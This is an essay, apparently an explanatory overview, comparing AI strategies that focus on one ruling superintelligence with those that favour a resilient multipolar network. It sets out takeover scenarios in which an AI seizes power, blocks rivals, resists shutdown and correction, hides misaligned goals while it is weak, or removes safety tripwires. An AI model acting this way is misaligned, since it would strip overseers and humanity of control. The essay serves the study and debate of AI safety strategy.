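# One ruling superintelligence or a broad network of them: which question should AI strategy put first?

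## What a singleton is, what a broad network is, and the two rival questions

AI strategy is the study of what governments, companies and researchers can do now to make advanced AI turn out well for humanity. People who work on it disagree about where to begin. Some expect the first AI system that far surpasses human beings to gain control of the world, or think this likely enough to plan around. They ask how that system's builders can make it friendly to humanity. Others think the better question is how to promote a broad, resilient network of greater-than-human intelligences that reflects human values and in which no member is strong enough to overrule all the rest.

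The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) stated the concern with the first system early and plainly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Such a system might well have no rival and could thwart any attempt to interfere with it, so its "top goal should be friendliness." Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2018) disagreed in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*. They argued that if people will have enough control over the first system to give it the right goal, people should use that control to set up many AI systems that check and balance one another. They borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's point that political thought advanced when thinkers stopped asking "Who should rule?" and began to ask whether there had to be a single ruler.

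The choice matters because the two questions call for different work. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, notes that if one AI ends up deciding everything, getting its values right might be the only problem that counts. In a world of many agents, it may matter more to set up institutions that keep cooperation worthwhile for everyone, including humans. The same split also appears in relations between states. According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on how advanced AI could shift power among nations, dominance by one nation would require secrecy, acceleration, military research and extreme hawkishness, while a lasting balance would require verification, transparency and multinational agreements.

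Some of these efforts even conflict with each other. Millidge points out in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that many defences against a hostile AI would also stop a friendly one from removing its hostile rivals. Anyone counting on a benevolent ruler therefore has a reason to worry about the defences that supporters of a network want to build.

Most of the attention has gone to the single system. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) describes the field's most prominent safety and governance concerns as entirely about managing one AI entity. Millidge sees the same focus in most discussion "up until recently" and suspects that it reflected the market, because people found a single ruler easy to imagine when OpenAI was years ahead and harder to imagine once several laboratories were nearly level. Millidge admits that this shift proves little, since the one-ruler view also predicts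 a tight race.

### The terms of the dispute

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom's 2003 definition is similar. It allows for a network of computers as well as a single machine, but excludes corporations and the scientific community. Bostrom thought these were too loosely integrated to count as intellects, since nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

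Peterson and colleagues use a broader definition of superintelligence. They ask the reader to imagine a box with a window, through which someone passes in problems and offers rewards. A box of algae and fish solves very few of the problems, one with a person in it solves more, and one that holds an industrial civilisation solves vastly more. By that measure, civilisation is already a superintelligence, the network already exists, and the task is to fit the new machines into it. On the more usual definition, which covers AI systems or organised groups of them, these conclusions don't follow, and the arrival of the first superintelligence is still an event to prepare for.

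An AI system is aligned, or "friendly" in older writing, if it has goals whose pursuit is good for humanity. The standard example of failure is Bostrom's machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The machine has no malice, but it does harm because it is very good at pursuing a goal nobody should have given it.

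Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research faster. I. J. Good, whom Hoffman quotes, reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every such activity could design an even better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom thought in 2003 that going from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

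The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry defines a decisive strategic advantage as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. What counts as sufficient changes over time. A weapon that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 would not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a state with enough missiles to ruin every other country would not necessarily be able to govern any of them.

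The first-system question comes from a scenario in which self-improvement turns a modest lead into a huge one, and the huge lead gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage, which lets the holder decide what happens next. Whether the outcome is good then depends on whether the holder is aligned.

### Bostrom's definition and the trouble with it

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The term comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency's powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

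A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody else could threaten or thwart, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Bostrom also counts a world where all advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, and one where a single moral code spreads everywhere and enforces itself. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, and Bostrom wanted one word for whatever has that ability.

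A singleton also need not look like a ruler. A machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions, such as security, and leaving room for an enormous variety of agents with their own goals. The *Singleton* entry on LessWrong, a site for discussing AI risk, adds that this diversity would have to stay within strict limits, and that a singleton might obliterate civilisation on coming to power. The EA Forum entry on the same term says that humanity would form a singleton if it behaved roughly like a coherent agent.

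Definitions this broad make it hard to set "singleton" against "network". Suppose the moral code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it, and can monitor and enforce compliance, the holdouts have a selfish reason to join, and in time everyone does. No one is in charge, but Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole world. A network with effective common rules can therefore also be a singleton.

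Peterson and colleagues, who want to avoid any "unitary" takeover, come very close to this themselves. To defend against attacks with advanced nanotechnology, they propose that many parties simultaneously deploy a system of watchers that also watch one another. The system would hold "an effective monopoly of force" and act at once against any watcher that malfunctioned. That sounds a lot like Bostrom's first power. It is less clear whether the system would have the second, because its rules would only keep interactions voluntary, which may be too little to steer the world anywhere. Bostrom's definition depends on the powers an agency has, whether or not it uses them. An arrangement that can only keep the peace may therefore not be a singleton, even though a machine that could levy taxes but only keeps the peace would be one.

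### Three cases

Most of the dispute is about something narrower than Bostrom's singleton. Hoffman uses the word to mean a single superintelligent agent that controls everything, and contrasts it with a stable world in which several agents each control some resources. This contrast doesn't distinguish between worlds of many agents that have rules binding them all and those that don't.

| Case | Who has the last word | Example | Singleton on Bostrom's definition? | Broad network? |
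|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruling agent | One AI system, or one group that commands it | A machine that nobody can thwart | Yes | No |
| Many agents under enforced common rules | The rules, which no member can suspend alone | A constitutional world republic with many AI systems in it | Yes, if the rules are strong and prescriptive enough | Yes |
| Many agents with no common authority | Nobody | Rival states that deter one another | No | Yes |

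A broad network can have enforced common rules or no common authority at all, and its supporters disagree about which they want. The difference between a ruled network and a single ruling agent is who can suspend the rules. If one company runs the AI that enforces them and could switch it to other purposes, the world has one ruling agent, regardless of its constitution. Humanity today is closest to having no common authority. Hoffman describes the current situation as multipolar, meaning that there are several powers, and potentially unstable.

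### The spectrum between the extremes

Power can be more or less concentrated within each of these cases. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann describes a scale from unipolar to multipolar. At the unipolar end, a single superintelligent system under one global authority keeps the world stable through strict surveillance and enforcement. Further along, a few governments each run a national AI project. Beyond that, a wide array of companies, nonprofits and public-interest groups work together on shared projects. At the multipolar end, AI agents, people and hybrids of the two cooperate through common protocols, institutions and norms.

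Millidge divides the multipolar part of the scale into an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems and a "fully diluted" world of almost countless ones. With five players, each has to anticipate what the other four will do, so game theory applies. With billions, hardly any single move matters, and economics and evolutionary theory help explain which kinds of agent prosper and multiply. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) belongs near the fully diluted end. It treats artificial general intelligence as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of specialised agents in which people mainly direct and verify the work. The paper argues that demand for many particular services favours many cheap, specialised agents over one system that does everything.

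A scenario's place on this scale depends on how many independent parties could refuse and not be overruled, rather than on how many AI systems exist. In one story from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into a single datacentre complex, inspect one another for cheating, and together create one superintelligence that serves all their governments. The essay classifies this outcome as multipolar, despite the single system, because no nation dominates the others. Conversely, a firm running a million copies of an AI that all work for it would still count as one party.

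A position on the scale also doesn't determine whether common rules exist. A few national projects might be bound by a treaty or restrained only by threats. In another story in the same essay, the leading nations hold each other back for a time through "Mutually Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence, and then reach a treaty that AI systems enforce.

### Likelier, better, or more deserving of effort

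Writers on both sides often fail to separate claims about which outcome is likelier, which is better, and which question deserves the work. Bostrom judged in 2005 that a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, but held that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Millidge leans towards expecting a multipolar outcome, on what the essay calls weak circumstantial evidence, but does not conclude that this is good news, because competition among many AI systems might push them away from human interests. Duettmann, who works with the Foresight Institute, which funds decentralised AI projects, asks only that people give multipolar outcomes more attention, and does not insist that they are likelier or better.

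*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* attaches numbers to the first two claims. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project attempts a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it attempts a multipolar one. It gives a unipolar attempt a one-in-four chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and a multipolar attempt a three-in-four chance. Existential catastrophe here means that humanity is destroyed or loses all power over its future. Together, these estimates imply about a 17% chance of a unipolar world that survives, 25% for a multipolar one and 58% for catastrophe. They are one writer's guesses and shouldn't be relied on, but they show how the more likely attempt can also be the one more likely to end in catastrophe.

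Priority also depends on how much difference the work makes. Let *p* be the chance that one agent ends up ruling. Suppose a given amount of effort on that agent's goals would raise the chance of a good result by *a* if it does rule, and the same effort on institutions would raise it by *b* if a network prevails. The comparison is then between *p* × *a* and (1 − *p*) × *b*, and which is larger depends on the numbers. For example, if *p* is one in five, *a* is ten percentage points and *b* is one, work on the ruler's goals raises the overall chance of a good result by two points and work on institutions raises it by 0.8, even though a network is four times as likely.

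Effort can also change *p* itself. On the essay's figures, shifting ten percentage points of probability from unipolar to multipolar attempts would add five points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, provided the odds within each kind of attempt stayed the same. Peterson and colleagues want roughly this kind of gain. They agree with Bostrom that AI is more likely to surge ahead suddenly than to arrive gradually, and that the sudden path is more dangerous. Unlike him, they would rather people worked to prevent a takeover by any single system than to perfect the goals of the system that takes over.

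Critics reply that any broad network would have to include the first superintelligence, so the friendliness of that superintelligence still comes first. This is also a claim about priority, and someone could accept it while believing that a network is more likely and better than a singleton.

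## The case for making the first superintelligence friendly

The view that everything depends on the first superintelligence got an early book-length statement in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). A year earlier Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in order to build a superintelligence. Bostrom argued along the same lines in 2003 and worked the view out at length in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In outline, the argument runs:

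1. An AI that can improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly.
2. The first system to do this would be so far ahead that nobody could stop it.
3. Almost whatever its goals were, it would have reason to keep rivals from arising.
4. Its goals would therefore settle the future.
5. If those goals were wrong, nobody would get a second attempt.

How fast AI can improve itself and how much power a lead would bring are empirical questions. The claim about rivals is mostly conceptual, since it concerns what follows from having goals at all. If the system keeps its goals, the earlier steps imply that those goals would determine the future. The claim that there is no second attempt is partly conceptual, because it depends on what it means for a system to be beyond correction, and partly empirical, because it depends on how much people can learn from weaker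 systems.

### From self-improvement to power

Yudkowsky's default scenario in 2001 was a single "seed" AI, a program designed to improve itself. Transistors switch much faster than neurons fire, and a program can add hardware and rewrite its own code, so he expected recursive self-improvement to be fast. He asked designers to plan for a rise to superintelligence within weeks or hours. The system would then have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world."

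Yudkowsky gave an example of how thinking alone might lead to physical power. An AI that understood how proteins fold could design proteins that work as tiny machines, order the matching DNA from one commercial laboratory and have another turn it into protein. AI systems have since become very good at predicting how proteins fold, but none has gained physical power this way. This counts against this route more than against the general claim, because Yudkowsky also thought that a mind well beyond ours would be enormously powerful without any special technology, in ways people can't list in advance. He may be right, but the claim is hard to test if no one can say beforehand what those ways are.

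The figure of weeks or hours was partly a safety margin. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer designing it should assume ten times the expected traffic. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to think like the engineer, though he also considered a very fast rise the most likely outcome. He added that, on simple arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of an AI that decides humanity's whole future deserves as much weight as the certainty of an AI that runs one city's traffic. But supporters of a network can point to stakes just as large, such as a permanent tyranny, so this arithmetic doesn't settle which question should come first.

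Bostrom's version requires weaker assumptions. In his 2005 note on singletons, he describes an agency that gets a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology and uses it to stop others from catching up, especially in fields that matter for its own security. This could take years, as long as everyone else is further behind than that. The outcome depends on how the leader's speed compares with its lead over the next project, which was a large part of what Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008.

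### Why the first system would stop its rivals

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means, including resources and their own survival, which it calls instrumental convergence. For example, a superintelligence built to make paperclips would have no interest in ruling anyone, but it would make more paperclips if it prevented people from switching it off and a second superintelligence from using the same matter for something else. The book also claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If both claims are right, builders can't count on a very intelligent system to become kind by itself, or to leave them in charge if it doesn't.

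Yudkowsky thought that a friendly system would have reason to stop rivals too. He argued that if every new superintelligence set up its own independent society, most might be good, but sooner or later an aggressor would appear and swallow everyone who lacked perfect defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. But if defences were perfect, nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a society whose rulers tortured them. He proposed a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would serve as the operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make harming someone without their consent as impossible as breaking a law of physics, and would otherwise leave people free.

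The card argument depends on facts that nobody knows yet. An aggressor would have to appear before the others had good enough defences, and Yudkowsky granted that either attack or defence could have the advantage at the limit of technology.

The general claim about goals also has limits. A system whose only goal is to finish a short task would gain little from world domination, and a system with larger aims might lose less by bargaining with a rival than by fighting. Yudkowsky and his later co-author Nate Soares, MIRI's president, now allow for such bargains. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that several AIs might build one successor to represent their combined goals, or even merge. Humanity would still face a single agent and would have had no part in the deal.

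The first system's goals would settle the future only if it also kept them. We have reason to expect that it would, because letting its goals change would usually mean failing at the ones it has now. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that a singleton could redistribute resources in any way, so what people owned beforehand would matter only if its goals made it matter. Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be perpetually stable.

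A friendly system with fixed goals need not freeze the world, though. Yudkowsky's ideal was an AI that would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what acting well requires. He also left the choice of political order to the AI, including the choice between a ruler and a network. If no single entity can safely hold so much power, a friendly AI would work this out and set up many independent civilisations instead. This is a clever answer to people who distrust concentrated power, but it works only if the builders succeed in making the AI that wise, and the main reason to want a network is that they might not.

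### Why there may be no second attempt

Engineers usually learn from failures. In 2001 Yudkowsky tried to preserve some opportunity to do so by proposing that any self-improving program count its improvements. If a program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, then reaching 50,000 without human review should make it stop improving itself and call its programmers, and reaching 51,000 should shut it down. Yudkowsky called the mechanical version of this safeguard a makeshift, because it works only on a program too limited to notice and remove it. A more capable AI would have to want the safeguard, so its goals would already have to be good.

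Yudkowsky and Soares build their 2025 book around a similar threshold, the point at which an AI becomes able to kill everyone and to resist attempts to change its goals. Developers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to keep the AI from ever trying either one after it. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's online supplement, gives the hypothetical example of someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job, so the trial is little evidence of what he'd do with an army.

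Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if developers tricked an AI into thinking it had a real chance to seize power, they would learn only about an AI weak enough to be fooled, which is not the one they need to know about. Even if developers could read an AI's thoughts, their prediction of what it would do with real power would rest on an untested theory of how minds change as they become superintelligent. Newton's mechanics passed a huge number of tests but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light, and the only warnings were small anomalies, such as an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

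Critics mostly object to the idea that people would reach the threshold unprepared. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, argues that if progress is continuous, humanity will get more than one shot. She says the "one shot" claim assumes that today's AI systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach anyone anything about it. *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) replies that practice does not provide a second attempt. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and there were time for only one attempt to deflect it, engineers' existing knowledge of spacecraft would help, but they would still have only one attempt.

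Yudkowsky makes the same point in a discussion of *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement, by comparing AI to a dragon raised in a city. The people raising it must know how to control it by the time it can burn the city down, whether it grows up in a day or in ten years. Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to keep untrustworthy AI under control, answered that a change of conditions doesn't by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Anyone who expects a safety method to fail at the threshold therefore has to say which change would break it.

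Yudkowsky suggested some things that might change at the threshold: the AI would be smarter than any human, earlier AI systems would have written it, and it would have options that no AI had during training. He also asked readers to suppose that two dozen things change. If twelve show up early in weaker systems, and clever researchers foresee half of the rest, six remain unforeseen. The example illustrates well how careful people could still fail, but it isn't evidence that six is the right number or that any of the six would be fatal.

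Another reply is that failures would give plenty of warning. *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, and the discussion below it argue against the Bob story on the grounds that there would be many generations of Bobs. Early ones would do an intern's work, later ones would manage teams, and one might actually run a town before any ran a country. If their goals were bad, increasingly large failures would reveal this. Humanity might still ignore those failures, but then it would have "had many shots and missed them all."

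Much of this disagreement is about whether badly aligned systems would hide their goals while they are weak. If they misbehave openly, developers can learn from gradual progress, but if they behave well only because they can't yet win, their good behaviour is no evidence of good goals. Shlegeris agrees that this second possibility is the main reason for fear. One participant in the discussion of *The Problem* guessed that a three-year period with roughly human-level AI before superintelligence would make a takeover about three times less likely, which shows how someone can accept the threshold and still reject near-certain doom. Tests on an AI that can't take over still leave the step to one that can untested, and how likely that step is to go wrong remains an empirical question.

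### From building it first to not building it

In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted a friendly superintelligence built soon. He expected making an AI friendly to take less than a tenth of the programming effort that went into the rest of it, so a project that did this work could keep up with projects that skipped it. He opposed regulation because lawmakers would probably impose rules that sounded safe and didn't work. He thought a ban was impossible because humanity lacked the unity to enforce one, and he expected giving up computing technology to be at least as hard as giving up nuclear weapons. As computers grew more powerful, he argued, AI would come within reach of governments outside the ban, then smaller groups, and eventually a lone hacker.

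By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were calling for a worldwide halt. The main change was in how hard they thought the technical problem was. Yudkowsky had already described a situation in 2001 in which his optimism would not hold. With enough computing power, developers could create an AI by directed evolution, generating many variants and keeping the ones that work, without understanding how to design one. Friendliness would then be harder to achieve and take up most of the effort, so a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive this with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred.

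Modern AI is close to that case. Developers don't write a system's abilities by hand. They train it, using vast amounts of computation to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Like evolution, training produces programs that nobody designed in detail or fully understands. In *Aligned to whom?*, another part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity can't currently get any particular goals into an AI, and they call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp." If they are right, a well-meaning project gains nothing by being first, because it would lose control of what it had built, as anyone else would.

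The change took several years. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky still saw no way to get everyone to hold back. A *Time* article, quoted in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), called for a shutdown and suggested that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute would probably put policy and communications ahead of research, and one of its aims was an agreement among major governments. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* then set out an example, which would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research.

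The obstacles to a ban that Yudkowsky listed in 2001 remain. Training the strongest systems takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can track more easily than ordinary computers. But better methods could reduce the number needed, which is a reason to restrict research as well. The case for a halt therefore rests more on pessimism about the alternatives than on any proof that a halt would hold. People who are less pessimistic propose milder measures. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports on a plan for a verified slowdown between the United States and China, which would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

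The reasoning about goals has changed much less than the advice. Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that intelligence does not guarantee good values and that a superintelligence must have the right goals before it can resist correction. They also keep an older proposal for those goals, coherent extrapolated volition. Roughly, the AI would look for what all living humans would agree on if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be. They regard debate about this as a distraction today because it encourages people to think of superintelligence as a prize.

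Yudkowsky and Soares have, however, stopped relying on a single AI or a sudden leap. *Contra Collier on IABIED* points out that the AI in their book's takeover story can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost power. The book also allows for thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting for the right day to act. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single AI that wins by being first "seems plausible", but they don't insist on it. Collier doubts that the argument still holds after this change. Without a radical break in progress, she finds it hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

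If the argument still holds, it is no longer a special reason to focus on a singleton, because it applies to any superintelligence, or any group of them, that could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to networks, arguing that a scheme in which several superintelligences police one another would also have to work the first time it mattered.

### What a good singleton could do

Bostrom also gives reasons beyond avoiding disaster to want a singleton, provided it is a good one. He lists four coordination problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent powers at the top.

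Arms races are the most familiar coordination problem. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, at enormous cost and with a constant risk of war, because neither could safely stop alone. Bostrom expected weapons based on nanotechnology to create a worse version of the same problem. A singleton could ban the weapons and enforce the ban on everyone at once.

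Space colonization could also become a race. Colonists who burn everything they find to launch the next wave of ships would reach the best places before colonists who settle each new star system and build something worthwhile there. According to Bostrom, Hanson's model of this process predicts that without a singleton, such a race would burn up the "cosmic commons". A singleton could limit how fast anyone expands and how much they use up on the way.

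Bostrom's third problem is extreme inequality. A company or state that got superintelligence first could take most of the world's resources. By contrast, the friendly superintelligence Yudkowsky described in 2001 would have offered each of the roughly six billion people then alive an equal share of the solar system. Bostrom partly acknowledges a difficulty with relying on a singleton to prevent such inequality, which is that the winning company might become one itself. A singleton can therefore prevent it only if the singleton exists before the breakthrough or if the first superintelligence is itself the fair singleton. The second option requires getting that system's goals right.

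The last problem is that minds could evolve in a harmful direction. If minds can run on computers, they can copy themselves in moments, and those most willing to do so will soon outnumber everyone else, whatever their other values. Yudkowsky considered a similar danger, a population that clones itself into poverty within seconds. One of his remedies was a rule that nobody may create a new mind without giving it a minimum share of resources. Somebody has to enforce such a rule everywhere, because even one place that ignored it could produce most of the future population. Bostrom's singleton would enforce it by changing which traits help a mind to multiply.

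These four problems are strong reasons to want effective common rules rather than many powers with no common authority, but they don't favour a single ruling AI in particular. A world republic that no member could overrule could also ban weapons or tax the winners of an AI race. The problems are therefore not an argument against a broad network under enforced rules, if people can build one in time.

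### The risk of a bad singleton, and how likely any singleton is

Bostrom's own main caution is that when a singleton goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad." A country with a ruinous economic system can fall behind its neighbours, some of its people can leave, and ideas and inventions can come in from elsewhere. Its reformers can look to more successful countries as models, and in the worst cases other states can invade. Bostrom points out that none of these protections would work inside a bad singleton. A good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself for this reason, but that only helps if it is good to begin with.

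Creating a singleton could also be dangerous in itself, especially if one nation tried to do it by force while others could still fight back. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent one could take a lot of resources and be risky in some situations.

Bostrom thought a singleton would probably form, mainly because of the long movement from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, might carry this trend further, while wider use of cryptography might hold it back. A catastrophe could also create support for a singleton, much as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

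The historical trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up, so political units have also been getting smaller. Bostrom's estimate also has no date and covers every kind of singleton, including a democratic world republic that takes centuries to form. Someone could accept it and still think the first superintelligence is unlikely to rule the world.

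## The case for a broad, resilient network that reflects human values

Supporters of a broad network can accept much of the case for fearing the first superintelligence. If a system far ahead of everyone else could do as it liked, they argue, people should try to keep any system from getting that far ahead, instead of assuming that one will and asking how to make it good.

The fullest account of this view comes from people connected with the Foresight Institute. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann outlined it in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, and the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of their book *Gaming the Future*, added detail.

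### Civilisation as a superintelligence

Peterson and colleagues hold that civilisation is already a superintelligence and is roughly aligned with people. They describe it as a vast number of people, organisations and programs that make requests of one another. A baker asks a mill for flour, and the mill asks a bank for a loan. Most of these dealings are voluntary, so each side takes part only if it expects to gain. Such dealings therefore tend to make some people better off and no one worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. The tendency is imperfect, since factories pollute and people misjudge their own interests, but laws and customs have had thousands of years to strengthen it.

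Civilisation has no overall goal like that of Bostrom's paperclip machine. Peterson and colleagues say it instead has a "tropism", a tendency to grow in certain directions, as a plant grows towards light. They think this makes it safer. If one all-powerful agent has a slightly wrong goal, the error affects everything it does. Civilisation is a compromise among parties with very different ends, so no single party's error about what is good affects everything.

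Peterson and colleagues also argue that civilisation has long dealt with members more capable than any individual, such as states and large companies. Their interests often differ from those of their citizens and customers, yet civilisation has mostly coped with them. Peterson and colleagues would introduce advanced AI the same way, with many parties using systems at the same time for different purposes. They think replacing civilisation with a better design is unrealistic, and they doubt that the replacement would serve most people.

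The comparison with states and companies is limited because both consist of people. That restricts how fast they can think and act, and a company can't carry out an order if all its staff refuse. An AI system might copy itself overnight and need nobody's consent. Humanity's experience with organisations is therefore good evidence that civilisation can absorb powerful members that depend on people, but much weaker evidence that it can absorb members that don't.

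Voluntary exchange also protects only those who have something to exchange. Peterson and colleagues expect AI eventually to make human skills worth little or nothing. But AI would also make the economy so productive that anyone who owned part of it would earn enormous returns, so they want everyone to own some capital. They favour the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal of an "Inheritance Day", on which every living person would receive an equal share of space's unclaimed resources. Nobody would lose property they already had, which should reduce opposition. Trustees would release most of each share gradually, because few people have experience managing such wealth.

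The Foresight Institute chapter adds the economists' point that even someone who is better at everything can gain by specialising and trading. That's true, but it doesn't ensure that the weaker party earns enough to live on, or that the stronger one prefers trading to seizing what the weaker one has. The chapter attributes humanity's cruelty to animals to the lack of institutions that let species deal with each other voluntarily, and expresses hope that people can set up such institutions with AI in time. Shares in distant asteroids would likewise have value only while someone made the AI systems respect them.

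### The trouble with designing a good ruler

To build a friendly ruling superintelligence, someone must decide what goals to give it. Philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what is good, and Peterson and colleagues expect the breakthrough in AI to arrive before the question is settled. They also doubt that AI researchers are varied enough to speak for everyone else. More modest plans only partly avoid this problem. Yudkowsky has suggested a "Task AI" that would carry out limited jobs instead of ruling, but its designers would still need part of a theory of what is good, for instance to define which side effects count as harm.

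The Foresight Institute chapter gives another reason to doubt that designers could get the goals right. Evolution produced parental care as a means of spreading genes, but parents love their children for their own sake and mostly give no thought to their genes. The means that AI systems adopt might also become ends in themselves, and nobody knows how to predict which ones will.

A network doesn't need one agreed answer. The chapter's ideal is a system that "never has to come to an agreement about any one thing." People with incompatible ideals could each pursue their own, as long as nobody coerced anyone else. But somebody would still have to make value judgements about whose consent counts and where persuasion becomes manipulation. A superintelligence could probably talk people into deals that were bad for them. A rule against such deals would have to define what is good for people, which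 is much of the problem that supporters of a network hoped to avoid.

Peterson and colleagues make the task easier by aiming only to "depessimize", which means avoiding the worst outcomes without trying to reach the best one. People who can't agree on an ideal world may still agree that extinction and permanent tyranny are terrible.

Peterson and colleagues take the Constitution of the United States as their model. Its drafters had to design an institution far more powerful than any person and staff it with people they couldn't trust. James Madison wrote that no government would be necessary "if men were angels", and that a government of angels would need no controls. The drafters therefore gave each office limited powers and let the offices block one another. This made government slower, but Peterson and colleagues think the lower risk of tyranny is worth it. They would divide power among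 AI systems in the same way and give the systems conflicting goals, so that a bad one could not do the worst things.

Peterson and colleagues point out that the American Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years and much of it since, and that Switzerland and Britain have had some lasting success. But they chose these cases because they went well. Other countries have adopted similar divisions of power and still fallen into dictatorship. The Constitution also left slavery in place for more than seventy years, and enslaved people had no share in the power it divided. If AI systems held nearly all the power, a balance among them could leave humans in a similar position. Peterson and colleagues admit that AI is the harder case, since Madison's generation could draw on long experience of human nature and earlier governments.

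*Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists some dangers of concentrated power that apply even if that power starts in good hands. Competition for the top job would favour ruthless people. Attackers would have a single target. The organisation in charge would probably test its AI less thoroughly than outsiders around the world would, so the AI could deceive more easily.

A reader's comment on the same post argues that having several leading systems improves the chance that at least one is well aligned. People could not defeat a superintelligence by themselves, but in a conflict between two of them, human help might decide which one won. If five systems each have an independent 30% chance of being well aligned, there is about an 83% chance that at least one is, but an over 99% chance that at least one isn't. Having several systems therefore helps only if the well-aligned ones can contain the others,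 and it helps less if they all had similar training and share the same flaws.

### Why a bid for sole rule could start a war

An attempt to create a single ruler may be dangerous whether or not it succeeds. If a nuclear-armed government came to believe that a rival, or a rival's AI, would soon be able to take over the world, it would have a reason to attack while it still could. The Foresight Institute chapter calls this first-strike instability. It can arise even if the takeover would have failed, or if an AI capable of it is impossible, because the government would be acting on its beliefs.

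Suppose a government puts the chance of a successful takeover at *q*, would lose *L* if it happened, and would lose *C* by striking first to prevent it. Striking looks worthwhile roughly when *q* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is the permanent loss of independence, even a small *q* may be enough. Nuclear war would make *C* enormous too, so a government might still hold back. Sabotage or another non-nuclear attack would have a smaller *C*, making it more tempting, but it could still lead to a wider war.

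This argument applies even to attempts to build a friendly ruler, because rival governments could not easily check that the AI was friendly, or that it would be friendly to them. It is much weaker against a singleton that the major powers set up together.

A network doesn't automatically escape the problem either. It removes the temptation to strike first only once its members are confident that nobody can win that way. Peterson and colleagues raise the problem about their own plan, in which watchers watch one another and defend against nanotechnology. Countries could design such a system on computers well before anyone could build it, and all of them would gain by deploying it at the same time. But the first country able to build it might attack instead, and each might attack because it feared that another was about to. Peterson and colleagues call this a Hobbesian trap and "see no simple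 answer" to it.

### What makes a network resilient

A resilient network keeps working when some of its members fail or turn hostile. Peterson and colleagues borrow much of their approach from computer security, particularly the principle of least authority, which gives each part of a system only the powers it needs. Most personal computers don't follow this principle. A game that someone installs may be able to read that person's documents, so an attacker who takes over the game gets the documents too.

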